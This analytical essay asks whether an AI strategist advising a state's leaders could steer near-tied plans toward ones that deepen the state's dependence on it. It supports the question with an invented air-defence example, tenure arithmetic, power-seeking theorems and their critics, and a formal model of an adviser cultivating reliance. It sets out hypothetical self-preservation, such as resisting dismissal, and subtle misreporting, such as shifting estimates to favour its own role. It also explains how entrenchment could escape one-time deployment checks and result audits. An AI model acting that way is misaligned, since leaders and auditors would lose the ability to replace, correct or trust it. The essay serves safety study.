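# Self-entrenching advice: how an AI strategist could deepen a state's dependence on it

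## What self-entrenching advice is

Self-entrenching advice makes its giver harder to replace or ignore than the quality of the results requires. A familiar example is a management consultant whose every report recommends another study by the same firm. This report considers a similar risk with an AI *strategist*, a system that proposes or ranks military and strategic plans for a state's leaders, who keep the formal power to decide. Suppose the leaders follow its plans because they work very well. Those plans might also, one after another, route more of the state's business through the system and leave the state less able to manage without it, whether or not the system aims at this.

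No study has yet observed a superhuman strategist entrenching itself, and the systems in service today do more modest tasks. The US Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* describes AI agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds. Every US combatant command already uses the Maven Smart System, a digital map and data platform from Palantir, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026), and during the 2026 war with Iran, Maven ran Anthropic's Claude model to help generate and rank targets. At US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo, one tool summarised the previous 24 hours for the commander in about 15 seconds. An official there said this used to take four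 to five person-hours, but The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* notes that this figure has not been independently confirmed.

People still make the decisions, at least formally. The Department of War says that under Agent Network commanders "remain in charge of every decision", and leaders quoted in the U.S. Army's *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* describe the goal as human decisions at machine speed. Automated air defences are a partial exception. They complete engagements without human intervention, but only within limits a human set in advance, as War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* explains. None of these accounts describes a machine that ranks whole strategies for a head of government, so the AI strategist is an extrapolation from them.

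### Role, access and indispensability

A strategist's advice can enlarge the strategist's *role* (the decisions that pass through it), its *access* (the data, systems and people it can reach) and its *indispensability* (how hard it would be to replace with human staff or a rival system). These tend to grow together. For example, a strategist that allocates interceptor missiles needs the radar feeds, and after a year it holds the only full record of how the defence behaves under attack.

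*Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) describes the same effect on a smaller scale, between individuals and their AI assistants. Users who cannot move their shared history to another provider lose the accumulated calibrations and context when they leave. The paper builds on sociologist Richard Emerson's 1962 theory that A's power over B rises with B's dependence on resources A controls and falls as B's alternatives grow.

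A state can have alternatives to a particular AI vendor without having alternatives to AI. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the Pentagon went from one authorised vendor of frontier AI models on its highest-classification networks to eight. That presumably makes any single vendor easier to replace. But a ministry that had let its human planners go would gain much less from the change, since it would still depend on AI to do their work.

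### Reliance and dependence

*Reliance* is the share of decisions in which people do what the strategist advises. *Dependence* is what the state would lose without the strategist. In *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, Oberman (2026) gives an everyday example of reliance turning into dependence. A driver starts asking an assistant for directions. The assistant is usually right, so the driver stops checking, and reliance goes up. A year later, the driver can no longer work out the route alone and has become dependent on the assistant.

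A state can also rely heavily on a strategist while depending on it only slightly, or the reverse. A general staff might accept 95 percent of the strategist's plans while its own planners keep drafting a rival plan each time, and lose only a point or two of performance if the strategist became unavailable. Another government might consult its strategist only on missile defence, a tiny share of its decisions, and have nobody left who could do that job. In CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war*, the analyst Aaron McLean says that when hundreds of drones and missiles arrive within a few hours, no human team can decide in real time which to intercept, and with what. In the same report, the retired admiral Mark Montgomery makes a much milder claim about war in general, saying that you could fight one without AI, but it would be "less desirable".

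Research on ordinary users draws the line in roughly the same place. The criteria in *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with language models, do not count a preference for AI as dependency so long as other resources "remain available and functional". *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026), about software engineers, does not treat dependence as inherently a problem and reserves *overreliance* for trust that exceeds what the system can do. That seems right for states too. A state depends on its electricity grid, and nobody thinks it should stop. Dependence on a strategist is worrying to the extent that the state could have avoided it with little or no loss in results, and that no one decided to take it on.

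### Three air-defence plans

Here is an invented case. A city faces repeated missile raids, and the strategist puts three plans before the leadership.

| Plan | Estimated chance of stopping a raid | What the strategist gains |
|---|---|---|
| A. Human staff run the defence | 80% | Nothing new |
| B. Human staff run it; the strategist receives live data feeds | 79% | Access |
| C. The strategist allocates the interceptors | 78% | Access, a larger role and, in time, indispensability |

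These are *near-tied plans*, meaning their expected results are so close that outcomes alone will not show which was better. Now suppose that the strategist recommends C every time, and the leaders always agree. Over 100 raids, C stops about 78, where A would have stopped about 80. Luck alone typically moves such a count by about four raids either way, so telling the two plans apart by their results would take thousands of raids. The leaders also never see A's results. They can only compare C with last year's defence, from before they had a strategist, which stopped, say, 60 raids in 100. The strategist looks very successful by that comparison, and it really does stop 18 more raids in every hundred. But A would have stopped about two more still, which matters to the people those raids hit, and the leaders will not discover this from an ordinary review of results.

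The leaders could see that 80 is more than 78 if they get the table in that form. But the strategist produces the estimates as well as the ranking, and a shift of two points, well within the error of any such estimate, would put C on top. The strategist could also leave the figures alone and point out that C frees forty officers for other work, which may be true.

After two years of C, the plans are no longer tied. The human crews have not allocated a single interceptor under fire in that time, and plan A in their hands might now be worth 65 percent instead of 80. (The 65 is made up; how fast such skills decay is an empirical question.) C is now the best plan by 13 points, and an impartial auditor would recommend it. At the start, the city could have switched the strategist off and lost nothing, since A was slightly better, but now it would lose 13 points. The leaders' reliance on the strategist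 has not changed, since they followed every recommendation throughout.

Some standard measures would miss this. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes a traditional view in which people over-rely on an AI when they follow its incorrect advice and under-rely when they reject its correct advice. By this definition, leaders who adopt a 78 percent plan that works are doing neither.

Under the definition, advice is self-entrenching only if it deepens dependence "beyond what the quality of the results requires". If C stopped 95 raids in 100, the better defence would require a larger role for the strategist, and recommending C would not count as self-entrenching, even though dependence would grow just as much. "Quality" can be read more or less broadly. A state that wants to be able to fight with its networks down ought to count that ability in each plan's score, which would put A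 ahead by more than two points.

### In effect, by selection, by aim

A strategist that always recommends C could be doing so for quite different reasons, and the evidence one would need differs accordingly.

The weakest claim is that the advice is entrenching *in effect*, meaning that it raises dependence, whatever the cause. To show this, an investigator would measure what the state can do without the strategist, before and after the advice, and show that a nearly equal plan was available that would have preserved more of that ability. This does not require looking inside the model. *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) describes a mechanism that fits this claim and does not require the machine to have a motive. Automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's output, replaces a commander's judgement with deference,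 and that judgement develops only through practice.

Advice is entrenching *by selection* if training or procurement favoured advisers that give it. For instance, a ministry might renew contracts according to how much its officers use each product, without anyone intending to favour entrenching advice. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, built a toy version of this with a simulated news recommender. The recommender could score well by predicting clicks better, or by changing its audience into one whose clicks were easier to predict. The researchers then added an outer loop that periodically replaced the worst-scoring fifth of a group of recommenders with copies of the best. At the same level of performance, recommenders trained with this loop changed their audience more than those trained without it. The loop could select for influence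 whose benefits were not captured when an individual recommender learned one step at a time.

This is suggestive, though a toy recommender is very different from a war planner, and Krueger and colleagues stress that they built the simulation so that some influence would occur even without selection. Selection strengthened that influence. Their terms apply well here. An incentive is *present* if the behaviour would raise the score, *revealed* if the learner would learn the behaviour given enough capacity and training, and *pursued* if the learner actually does it. Showing that contract renewals reward a larger role would establish only that the incentive is present. Stronger evidence would come from comparing strategists of equal quality, some selected on battlefield results alone and others on results plus usage. If the second group recommended C more often, selection would be the likely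 cause.

The strongest claim is that the advice is entrenching *by aim*, meaning that the adviser chooses it because it raises dependence. This claim attributes an intention to a machine, and *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) offers a testable definition of intention. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under some other action would make the other action just as good for the agent. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Bob intended the payout, because he would no longer want the fire if he were going to get the money anyway. The damage to the car was a side effect, because he would still want the fire even if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

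The test would be to guarantee the strategist the larger role whichever plan the leaders pick. If it then switches its recommendation from C to A, the role was among its reasons. If it still recommends C, the role was probably a side effect, and something else, such as a poor estimate of what human crews can do, explains the recommendation. The definition covers means as well as final goals. The robot in another of their examples resists shutdown only so that it can fetch coffee, and it still counts as intending to stay on. A strategist could likewise aim at a larger role only to defend the city. The test is limited because it infers reasons from behaviour. Ward and colleagues show that its results match the agent's own reasons if the agent is robustly optimal and changes its behaviour only to gain utility. A strategist that did not believe the guarantee, or recognised it as a test, might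 give a misleading answer.

### Why an honest adviser asks for more access

At Nellis Air Force Base in 2025, an AI system took under a minute to produce courses of action that scored 97 percent for viability, while human planners took about 19 minutes and scored 48 percent. But War on the Rocks' *The Machine Staff* notes that the vendor had first normalised the data, cleaned up the spreadsheets and translated the narrative material. Knowing this, an AI strategist with no interest in its own position would rightly ask for clean live data.

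A single recommendation that an adviser be given more access is very weak evidence of self-entrenchment. Suppose an honest adviser recommends more access for itself in six cases out of ten, and a self-entrenching one does so in nine out of ten (both figures are invented). One such recommendation then multiplies the odds of self-entrenchment by 1.5, so a leader who began with 10 percent suspicion should raise it to about 14 percent. Choices between near-tied plans are the informative ones, because expected results give no reason to prefer either plan. A *tilt* is a steady preference, among near-tied plans, for those that enlarge the strategist's role.

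Even a tilt can have an honest explanation. The live feeds in plan B might make next year's plans better, a benefit that the success rate of a single raid doesn't measure. Krueger and colleagues make a similar allowance for a collision alarm, which changes how people drive by design. If the honest explanation is right, the later plans should improve.

### Sabotage, seizure of command and bad advice

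Self-entrenching advice produces good results, so checking the results doesn't expose it. This distinguishes it from sabotage, such as passing off a plan that is 40 percent effective as 80 percent effective, which the raids that got through would eventually reveal.

Self-entrenching advice also doesn't involve a seizure of command, in which a system acts without authority or against orders. In the air-defence case the leaders approve everything, and an official statement that they remain in charge of every decision would be literally true throughout. Oberman replies to this sort of reassurance that being "free to ignore it" describes a single exchange, whereas safety has to hold over a whole relationship. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) likewise argues that a permanent loss of human influence need not begin with an acute disaster and could come about through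 delegation and accumulated dependence. The paper adds that delegation alone is not enough to cause this loss, since people may keep effective decision rights, replacement options and institutions that can revise the arrangement. In the air-defence case the leaders still have their decision rights after two years, but replacing the system has become difficult.

Plain bad advice is a more familiar problem. Kane and Chaudhry cite a benchmark on which frontier models invented answers to between 27 and 85 percent of short factual queries, depending on the model and the task. A strategist that made such errors could lose a war. But errors that operators notice tend to shrink an adviser's role because, as Kane and Chaudhry point out, operators bypass systems they don't trust. Self-entrenching advice expands the role, because each good result is a reason to give the strategist the next decision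 too.

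## The argument from instrumental convergence

The main theoretical reason to expect advice aimed at entrenchment is *instrumental convergence*, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would find the same means useful, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. Its developers had in mind machines that act on the world directly, for instance by copying themselves onto other computers. An AI strategist can only make recommendations, so the argument needs some adapting to apply here.

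### The chess robot

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, asked his audience to imagine a robot built only to play chess. He counts a system as intelligent if it takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, whatever that goal is. An unplugged robot can't play chess, so an intelligent one would try to prevent anyone from unplugging it, even if nobody had programmed it with a survival instinct. It would also gather resources, since more resources make almost any goal easier to pursue, and it would protect its goal from being changed. An agent that loves books, for example, would resist acquiring the goal of burning them, because it would then work against what it now values. Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) calls these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them.

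In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) turned this into a general thesis. He argues that some things would raise an agent's chances of reaching its goal across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. For example, an agent whose goal extends some way into the future can often help achieve it by still being around later, which gives the agent a reason to preserve itself. Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. People file their tax returns without any urge to do so, because not filing would cause trouble that interferes with other things they want. A strategist's interest in keeping its post, if it had one, would likewise be a means to its other goals.

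### An agent that can only advise

Suppose a strategist has no money or weapons, cannot copy itself, and only ranks plans. The argument would then run as follows.

1. The strategist has a goal that reaches beyond the present task.
2. It would advance that goal further if it were still advising later on.
3. Whether it is still advising depends on the leaders, and their choice depends partly on what its earlier advice did to its access, its role and the number of officers who could take over.
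4. The strategist can foresee this.
5. So a plan that enlarges its role has an extra benefit, measured by the strategist's own goal, and it will recommend that plan whenever the benefit outweighs what the plan costs by the same measure.

The first step rules out a strategist whose only goal is to stop tonight's raid, because it gains nothing from being consulted next year. The fourth rules out a program that only matches interceptors to incoming missiles, because it has no model of the ministry that renews its contract. But a strategist that can predict how an enemy's ministries will react to a strike could presumably predict how its own ministry will react to a staffing plan, and Bostrom expects agents to recognise instrumental reasons more often as they become more intelligent. The argument is therefore more worrying for superhuman strategists than for the tools in service today.

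Since the leaders can dismiss it, a strategist with this incentive would also have strong reason to give excellent advice. Bostrom allows that an agent's best way to pursue instrumental ends may be to serve people well, but warns that it would do so only as long as circumstances made this useful to it. One would therefore expect a long run of successful plans both from a loyal strategist and from one that serves the state in order to keep its position.

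### What staying in post is worth

The air-defence case, where plan A (human staff in charge) stops 80 percent of raids and plan C (the strategist in charge) stops 78, gives a way to put numbers on the incentive. Suppose that a strategist that recommends A survives each annual review with probability 0.90. Its expected tenure is then 1/(1 − 0.90) = 10 years. Suppose that recommending C, and role-enlarging plans like it, raises the yearly figure to 0.95, because replacing the strategist has become more awkward. Expected tenure is now 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 years. (The jump from 0.90 to 0.95 is simply assumed here, while Oberman's model describes how an adviser could bring about something similar by cultivating reliance.)

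Suppose a strategist's goal is served only while it is in post, and a year in which it stops every raid scores 1. Without the tilt, it stops 80% of raids over an expected 10 years, for a score of 0.80 × 10 = 8. With the tilt, it stops 78% over an expected 20 years, for a score of 0.78 × 20 = 15.6. The tilt nearly doubles its expected score, while two more raids in every hundred succeed.

The exact figures matter less than how easily the tilt becomes worthwhile for the strategist. If the tilt lowers quality by two points, the strategist still benefits when its yearly chance of surviving the review rises from 90 percent to anything above 90.25 percent. It doesn't need to be very farsighted either. The tilt is still worthwhile if the strategist values each year at more than about 0.35 times the year before.

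However, a small risk of being caught would cancel the gain. Suppose the leaders have a 5 percent chance each year of noticing the tilt and dismissing the strategist for it. The yearly survival rate falls to 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, and the expected score drops back to 8. The chance of detection may be lower than 5 percent when plans are nearly tied, because the results do so little to reveal a tilt.

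### When a successor would do as well

So far, the strategist's goal has been served only while it is in post. Most people would hope to build a strategist that wants the city defended and doesn't mind who defends it. For that strategist the result is different, because the years after its dismissal also count. The table covers 30 years and, for simplicity, treats the expected tenures of 10 and 20 years as exact.

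| What the strategist's goal counts | Without the tilt | With the tilt |
|---|---|---|
| Success while it is in post | 8.0 | 15.6 |
| The city's success, if a successor would stop 80% of raids | 8.0 + 16.0 = 24.0 | 15.6 + 8.0 = 23.6 |
| The city's success, if a successor would stop 70% of raids | 8.0 + 14.0 = 22.0 | 15.6 + 7.0 = 22.6 |

If its successor would do as well, a strategist whose only goal is the state's success gains nothing by staying, and the tilt loses the city 0.4 of a year's worth of stopped raids. The strategist therefore has an incentive to entrench itself only if its goal differs from the state's or it believes it is better than whoever would replace it. With these figures, that belief gives it an incentive when it expects a successor to stop fewer than 76 percent of raids.

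A strategist's goal could plausibly differ only slightly from the state's. "The city is defended" and "the plans I recommend succeed" call for the same actions while the strategist is in post, and differ only over whether it should be replaced. If its developers score it only on how its own recommendations turn out, which is the obvious approach, training won't favor the first goal over the second.

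The strategist's belief might be mistaken or correct. In the air-defence case, it would be correct after two years of plan C, when human crews could manage only 65 percent, below the threshold of 76. Even a perfectly loyal strategist would then have a sound reason to remain, by the city's own standards, and the tilt could persist without a selfish goal.

"Successor" also needs some care when the strategist is software. Bostrom suggests that for agents that can easily duplicate themselves or switch bodies, the survival of a particular copy may matter little, and that the continuity of the goal matters more. A strategist with a goal of its own might then be quite content for the vendor to replace it with a newer version that has the same goal, while it resisted replacement by a human staff or by a rival's system. An auditor who looked only for favouritism toward one particular model would miss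 this. (*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes part of the picture, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Even if that is right, the calculation for a strategist with a fixed goal stands, since it turns on keeping the post.)

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

The tenure calculation assumes a particular goal. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to show something about goals in general. They work with Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves among a finite set of states, its actions set the odds of which state comes next, and a reward function gives each state a number. An optimal policy is a rule for acting that collects the most reward. They define the power of a state *s*, roughly, as the reward that an optimal agent could go on to collect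 from there, averaged over a range of possible reward functions:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

Here γ is the discount rate, which sets the weight given to later rewards, and V* is the total reward an optimal agent collects starting from *s*. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the starting state, which the agent can't control, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. Money gives a person power in this sense because it helps with many different goals.

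Turner and colleagues' central result is about "most" reward functions, in the sense of most ways of shuffling a given function's rewards among the states. Suppose one action leads to a set of options that contains a copy of everything another action leads to, plus something extra. Then, under certain conditions on the environment, the first action is optimal for at least as many shufflings as the second.

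Suppose a strategist can reach any of four permanent situations: being dismissed, running air defence, running logistics or running procurement. It aims to maximise its average reward over the long run. If each situation has a different reward, there are 24 ways to assign the four rewards, and dismissal gets the highest in only 6 of them. In the other 18, an optimal strategist avoids dismissal. With a thousand situations that involve staying in post, dismissal would come first in about one case in a thousand. Turner and colleagues make the same point with Pac-Man, in which being eaten by a ghost leads to a single "game over" state and staying alive leaves thousands of outcomes open. They conclude that agents which maximise average reward would generally stop people from deactivating them, if they physically could.

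Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems cover only optimal policies in finite environments that the agent observes completely. Even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal in complicated settings, though they expect the main conclusions to carry over. They also give an example in which gaining power is a detour for most reward functions. And they acknowledge that they don't yet understand formally when an agent that seeks power in their sense will take it away from others, which is the question that matters most to a state worried about dependence.

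The argument's largest assumption is that what the theorems show about most shufflings of a goal also applies to the goals people give strategists. Designers don't choose goals by shuffling. In the four-situation example, a ministry would be trying quite hard to get one of the 6 cases in which dismissal is best and the strategist accepts it. Another exception is the strategist from the table that wants only the city's success and would have an equally good successor. Turner and colleagues recognise that designers usually aim for a good reward function, but reply that it may be hard to specify one that avoids bad power-seeking. That may be true, but the theorems don't establish it.

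### Thorstad and Gallow

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) separates three claims that discussions of instrumental convergence tend to conflate: that certain things would help with a wide range of goals, that a wide range of agents would pursue those things, and that they would pursue them to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the welfare of others and the rule of law.

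His main target is the third claim, but self-entrenching advice requires only the second, in a fairly mild form, because a strategist that leans toward plan C is not trying to take over the world. Several of his objections apply to the second claim as well. He objects, for example, that the theorems assume almost nothing about the designers and that they model agents without much moral understanding. A strategist might understand that a city ought to be able to defend itself, and care about that.

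Thorstad also makes a more technical objection, in which he replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that an agent can roam but never leave. By the same counting argument, if Dreamland is big enough, most reward functions favour going there. For a strategist, Dreamland might be a retirement spent running any simulated campaign it liked. If a sensible agent would treat all of these states as much the same as being switched off, we learn little about shutdown by counting states. If it would prefer them, the ministry has an easy way to retire it. Either way, the count seems to depend on how the modeller divides up the world, and we have to ask what the particular agent values.

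In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that the desires of a superintelligent agent, Sia, are drawn at random, and asks what rationality alone would then lead us to expect. For any one-off choice between two acts with different expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires favour each act. He therefore asks whether some acts are more *likely* to be rational than others, given that we don't know which desires Sia has. He finds three such biases: toward acts that leave less to chance, toward preserving her desires, and toward acts that give her more choices later. He finds no such bias toward survival, gathering resources or improving herself. For example, if Sia only wants to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to acquire resources would delay her.

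Gallow's results are less reassuring about the air-defence case than they sound. He notes that a bias toward having more choices later isn't the same as a bias toward survival or power, although the two may overlap in some decisions. Plan C seems to be one of those decisions, since a strategist that allocates the interceptors will have more choices to make next year than one that doesn't. The bias against leaving things to chance might also favour Plan C if the strategist can predict its own allocations better than those of human crews. *Instrumental Convergence*, from If Anyone Builds It, makes a much stronger claim, that a superintelligence would prefer plans in which other agents make few or no relevant decisions. Gallow's results support at most a weak version of this claim.

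His probabilities are also easy to misread. They range over the desires Sia might have. If a random Sia had a 60 percent chance of favouring larger roles, that would mean that 60 in every 100 differently built strategists lean that way, not that any one of them does so in 60 percent of its decisions. A ministry buys one strategist, or a few, and each strategist's desires will influence every near-tied choice it makes.

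Gallow and Thorstad agree that something can be worth having without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because of the time it would take and the chance of failure. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, raises the related worry that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. The tenure calculation uses a simple account, on which an act promotes a goal if it raises the expected amount of success, so a reader who rejects that account has no reason to accept the 15.6 figure.

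### How weak a preference is enough

The best reply to the billionaire objection is that an adviser has to give up unusually little to gain a larger role. Gallow would have to give up years of his life to become a billionaire, while the strategist just has to rank one plan above another that is only two points better. Ranking plans is already its job, and it can do this without breaking any rule or taking anything by force.

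*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) offers a model that fits this reply fairly well. Its agent divides the universe into regions, values the state of each, and gathers resources in one region to use in another. More resources never reduce the agent's options, so it takes any that add to them unless its goals give it a specific reason not to. The paper uses "resources" broadly enough to include technology, and the term could presumably include access to a radar feed. The paper also shows, in Thorstad's restatement, that an agent that cares about a region only up to some limit will still draw resources from it when it can gain more than that limit elsewhere. When the plans are nearly tied, the limit is very low, so a small gain from a larger role would exceed it.

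Thorstad answers that designers choose how much the agent cares about each region, and could set the weight on the human region high. This answer works well for catastrophes, because a strategist that puts a great deal of weight on the city will not let it burn for any gain in its own position. It works less well for a tilt. Suppose a strategist's goal puts a small weight on success while it is in post and the rest on the city's success, whoever defends it. With a successor who would stop 80 percent of raids, the tilt gains 7.6 on the strategist's own success (15.6 minus 8) and loses 0.4 on the city's (24.0 minus 23.6). The strategist will therefore recommend the tilt, plan C, if it puts more than 5 percent of its weight on its own tenure.

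Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne note that AI systems might desire power, but not strongly enough to seek human extinction, much as a state can seek power without obliterating its rivals. They rightly offer this as a reason to doubt the most extreme conclusions. It is less reassuring about self-entrenching advice, because even a mild desire for power is enough to tilt an AI strategist's advice toward deepening a state's dependence on it.

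Turner has since qualified how people use his theorems. He now stresses that instrumental convergence depends on the AI as well as on the world and the set of possible plans. The world determines which plans exist and what each requires, but which plan an AI picks depends on how it generates plans and chooses among them, and that differs between systems. He applies this even to the argument that most plans for achieving some very hard goal are dangerous, whoever is choosing, which seems to avoid the AI's psychology altogether. In the air-defence case, the claim would be that most plans good enough to stop 78 percent of raids depend on the strategist. That may be true, but a strategist that checks each plan's effect on the human crews, and keeps looking until it finds plan A, is choosing from the same set of plans as one that stops at C.

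Probably the most important qualification to the weak-preference reply is that a weak preference could also favor A. If a strategist with a 6 percent interest in its own tenure will recommend C, then a modest concern for the city's ability to manage alone would bring it back to A, at no loss to the city. A tilt would therefore be easy to acquire or remove, and a trace of either preference could decide thousands of near-tied choices. The arithmetic doesn't establish which preference a real system would have. Training might leave a strategist with a slight interest in its position, a slight aversion to enlarging it, or neither, and experiments are needed to find out whether language models show such leanings.

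For a superhuman strategist, the argument justifies taking the possibility seriously, but not much more than that. Greater intelligence strengthens the step about foresight and may bring the strategist closer to the optimal agents in the theorems. But it doesn't determine whether the strategist's goal is the city's safety or its own record of successful plans, and the case that its aims would tilt its advice depends mostly on which goal it has.

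## A formal model of an adviser that cultivates reliance

The power-seeking theorems average over many possible goals, and much of the dispute about them concerns this averaging. Oberman avoids it by giving an adviser one ordinary goal, the approval of the person it advises, and working out when making that person rely on it more would serve that goal. Like the strategist, this adviser can only talk. The model is pure theory with invented numbers, so we can't use it to estimate how likely a real strategist is to behave this way, but it does show which quantities that likelihood depends on.

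### How reliance changes

In each round of the model, the person either does what the adviser says or does what they would have done anyway. The probability that they follow the advice is their reliance, *e*. It changes from one round to the next as follows:

$$e_{t+1} = (1-d)\,e_t + h\,(1-e_t)$$

Here *d* is the fraction of reliance that fades each round, and *h* is how strongly the adviser's message builds it. The *h* multiplies 1 − *e* because a message can only convert the share of behaviour that doesn't yet follow the advice. With *h* = 0.1 and no fading, reliance goes from 0 to 0.10, then to 0.19, then to 0.271. If reliance also fades by 5 percent a round, it levels off at *h*/(*h* + *d*), which is two thirds.

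In this model, reliance depends on how engaging or flattering the messages are, not on how good the advice is. Oberman assumed this so that the results would hold whether the advice is good or bad. The assumption is strange for a military strategist, though, because a state would presumably rely more on one whose plans win battles.

### When cultivation pays

The adviser chooses between two kinds of message. It can *answer*, giving the most useful reply and building no reliance (*h* = 0), or *cultivate*, giving a slightly less useful reply that builds reliance at rate *h* but reduces the approval the adviser receives that round by *c*. Each unit of reliance adds *a* to the approval it receives, on the theory that a person who already defers to an adviser questions the same answer less and rates it higher.

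Suppose the adviser cultivates once and then only answers. It loses *c* now. In the next round, reliance is higher than it would have been by *h*(1 − *e*), so approval is higher by *ah*(1 − *e*). This gain shrinks by a factor of 1 − *d* in each later round as reliance fades, and the adviser also discounts each round by a factor γ relative to the one before. Adding up all the later rounds gives a total gain of

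$$\frac{\gamma\,a\,h\,(1-e)}{1-\gamma(1-d)}$$

Cultivating is worthwhile if this exceeds *c*. The gain is largest when *e* = 0, so an adviser that wouldn't cultivate a complete sceptic wouldn't cultivate anyone. Setting *e* to 0 and solving for γ gives the patience threshold:

$$\gamma^* = \frac{c}{a\,h + c\,(1-d)}$$

Solving for *e* instead gives the level of reliance at which one more cultivating message no longer pays:

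$$\hat{e} = 1 - \frac{c\,\bigl(1-\gamma(1-d)\bigr)}{a\,h\,\gamma}$$

Oberman proves that an adviser at or below the threshold always answers. If reliance doesn't fade, an adviser above the threshold cultivates every round until reliance reaches *ê*, then answers in every later round. It cultivates early because that leaves more rounds for the benefits of a message to make up for what the adviser loses by sending it. If reliance does fade, the adviser may have to keep cultivating to maintain it. Oberman has no general proof for that case, but in one computed example reliance settled at two thirds and the adviser never stopped cultivating.

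### A worked example in weeks

Oberman's main example sets *a* = 1, *c* = 0.1, *h* = 0.01 and *d* = 0, which puts the threshold at 0.1/0.11, or about 0.909. For an adviser with a discount factor of 0.95, the first cultivating message raises reliance by one percentage point, which adds 0.01 of approval in every later round. All the later rounds together count for as much as 19 present ones, so the message gains 0.19 and loses 0.1. At a discount factor of 0.9, they would count for only 9, and the message wouldn't be worth sending.

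The gain shrinks as the person relies more on the adviser, and it no longer offsets the loss once reliance is near 0.47. If each message raises reliance by 1 percent of the remaining distance to full reliance, reaching that level takes 64 rounds.

Suppose, as an illustration, that each round is a weekly planning cycle. Over about 15 months, the leaders would go from ignoring the strategist to following it in almost half their decisions. The strategist would then stop cultivating reliance. An auditor who arrived in the second year would find it giving the most useful answers it could, and could easily conclude that it had earned its position that way.

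If a round is a week, a strategist with a discount factor of 0.95 values approval a year from now at about 7 percent of approval today. At the threshold of 0.909, it values that approval at less than 1 percent. With a discount factor of 0.99, it would value that approval at 59 percent and keep cultivating reliance until it reached about 0.90, which would take about four and a half years.

These results are sensitive to how quickly reliance fades. If the leaders' reliance faded by 5 percent in any week when the strategist merely answered, the threshold would rise to 0.952, so a strategist with a discount factor of 0.95 would never cultivate. If it faded by 10 percent, cultivation wouldn't be worthwhile however patient the strategist was. Nobody has measured this weekly rate in a cabinet or a general staff.

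### Approval is enough

The adviser in this model cultivates reliance only because reliance raises approval, and only if the relationship lasts long enough for the added approval to outweigh *c*. It has no wish for power, and its reward doesn't include survival, resources or the size of its role. It would still count as entrenching by aim under the definition of intention from Ward and colleagues, because it would stop cultivating reliance if someone guaranteed it the person's full reliance.

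Oberman concludes that "the dangerous capability is not intelligence; it is persistence." This seems hasty for a superhuman strategist. A more persuasive adviser would presumably build more reliance with each message while sacrificing less usefulness, so cultivating reliance would become worthwhile in a shorter relationship.

A strategist could have a similar incentive even if nobody rated its advice. Suppose its developers credit it with each successful plan that the leaders adopt. Each extra plan they adopt could add to its score, so reliance raises the score just as it raises approval in the model. The developers could instead credit it only with the improvement over what the human staff would have achieved. More reliance would then lower its score in the air-defence case, where human crews do slightly better. But the developers would need a trustworthy estimate of what the crews can do,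 and in that case the strategist supplies the estimates.

### A check made once, at deployment

Testing an adviser before deployment to confirm that it has little influence fails as a safeguard, because reliance can grow afterwards. Oberman shows this by measuring what a person can still guarantee for themselves whatever the adviser says. Suppose a person can do a hard task worth 1 or an easy task worth 0 each round, and would always do the hard one if left alone. The adviser recommends the easy task, and the person does it a fraction *e* of the time, where *e* is their reliance on the adviser. They can therefore guarantee themselves only 1 − *e* per round. At deployment *e* is 0, so the adviser passes the test. After 64 rounds of the worked example, the guarantee has fallen to about 0.53.

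Checking each message for how far it could shift the person's behaviour wouldn't help either. No message can shift behaviour by more than the current level of reliance, because the person ignores the advice the rest of the time. So every message passes, including the ones that raise reliance. A message can even build reliance while recommending what the person was going to do anyway. For example, a strategist might endorse the staff's own plan and add that only its live model could have confirmed it. Oberman proves that no limit calculated from reliance at launch, without regard to how long the relationship will last, can rule out an almost total loss of the guarantee, because a sufficiently patient adviser would exceed any such limit.

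A kind adviser also counts as a loss under this measure. If the adviser always recommended the hard task, the person would earn 1 every round, but their guarantee would still be 1 − *e*, because they would follow the adviser just as often if it turned against them. The measure is sensible when nobody can verify the adviser's motives.

However, a person can lose the guarantee without becoming dependent on the adviser. If someone switched the adviser off, the person in this example would immediately go back to earning 1 a round, because the model holds unaided skill fixed. The model covers what a state would lose if its strategist began giving bad advice, but not what it would lose if the strategist became unavailable, which caused the 13-point loss in the air-defence case.

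### What caps and resets achieve

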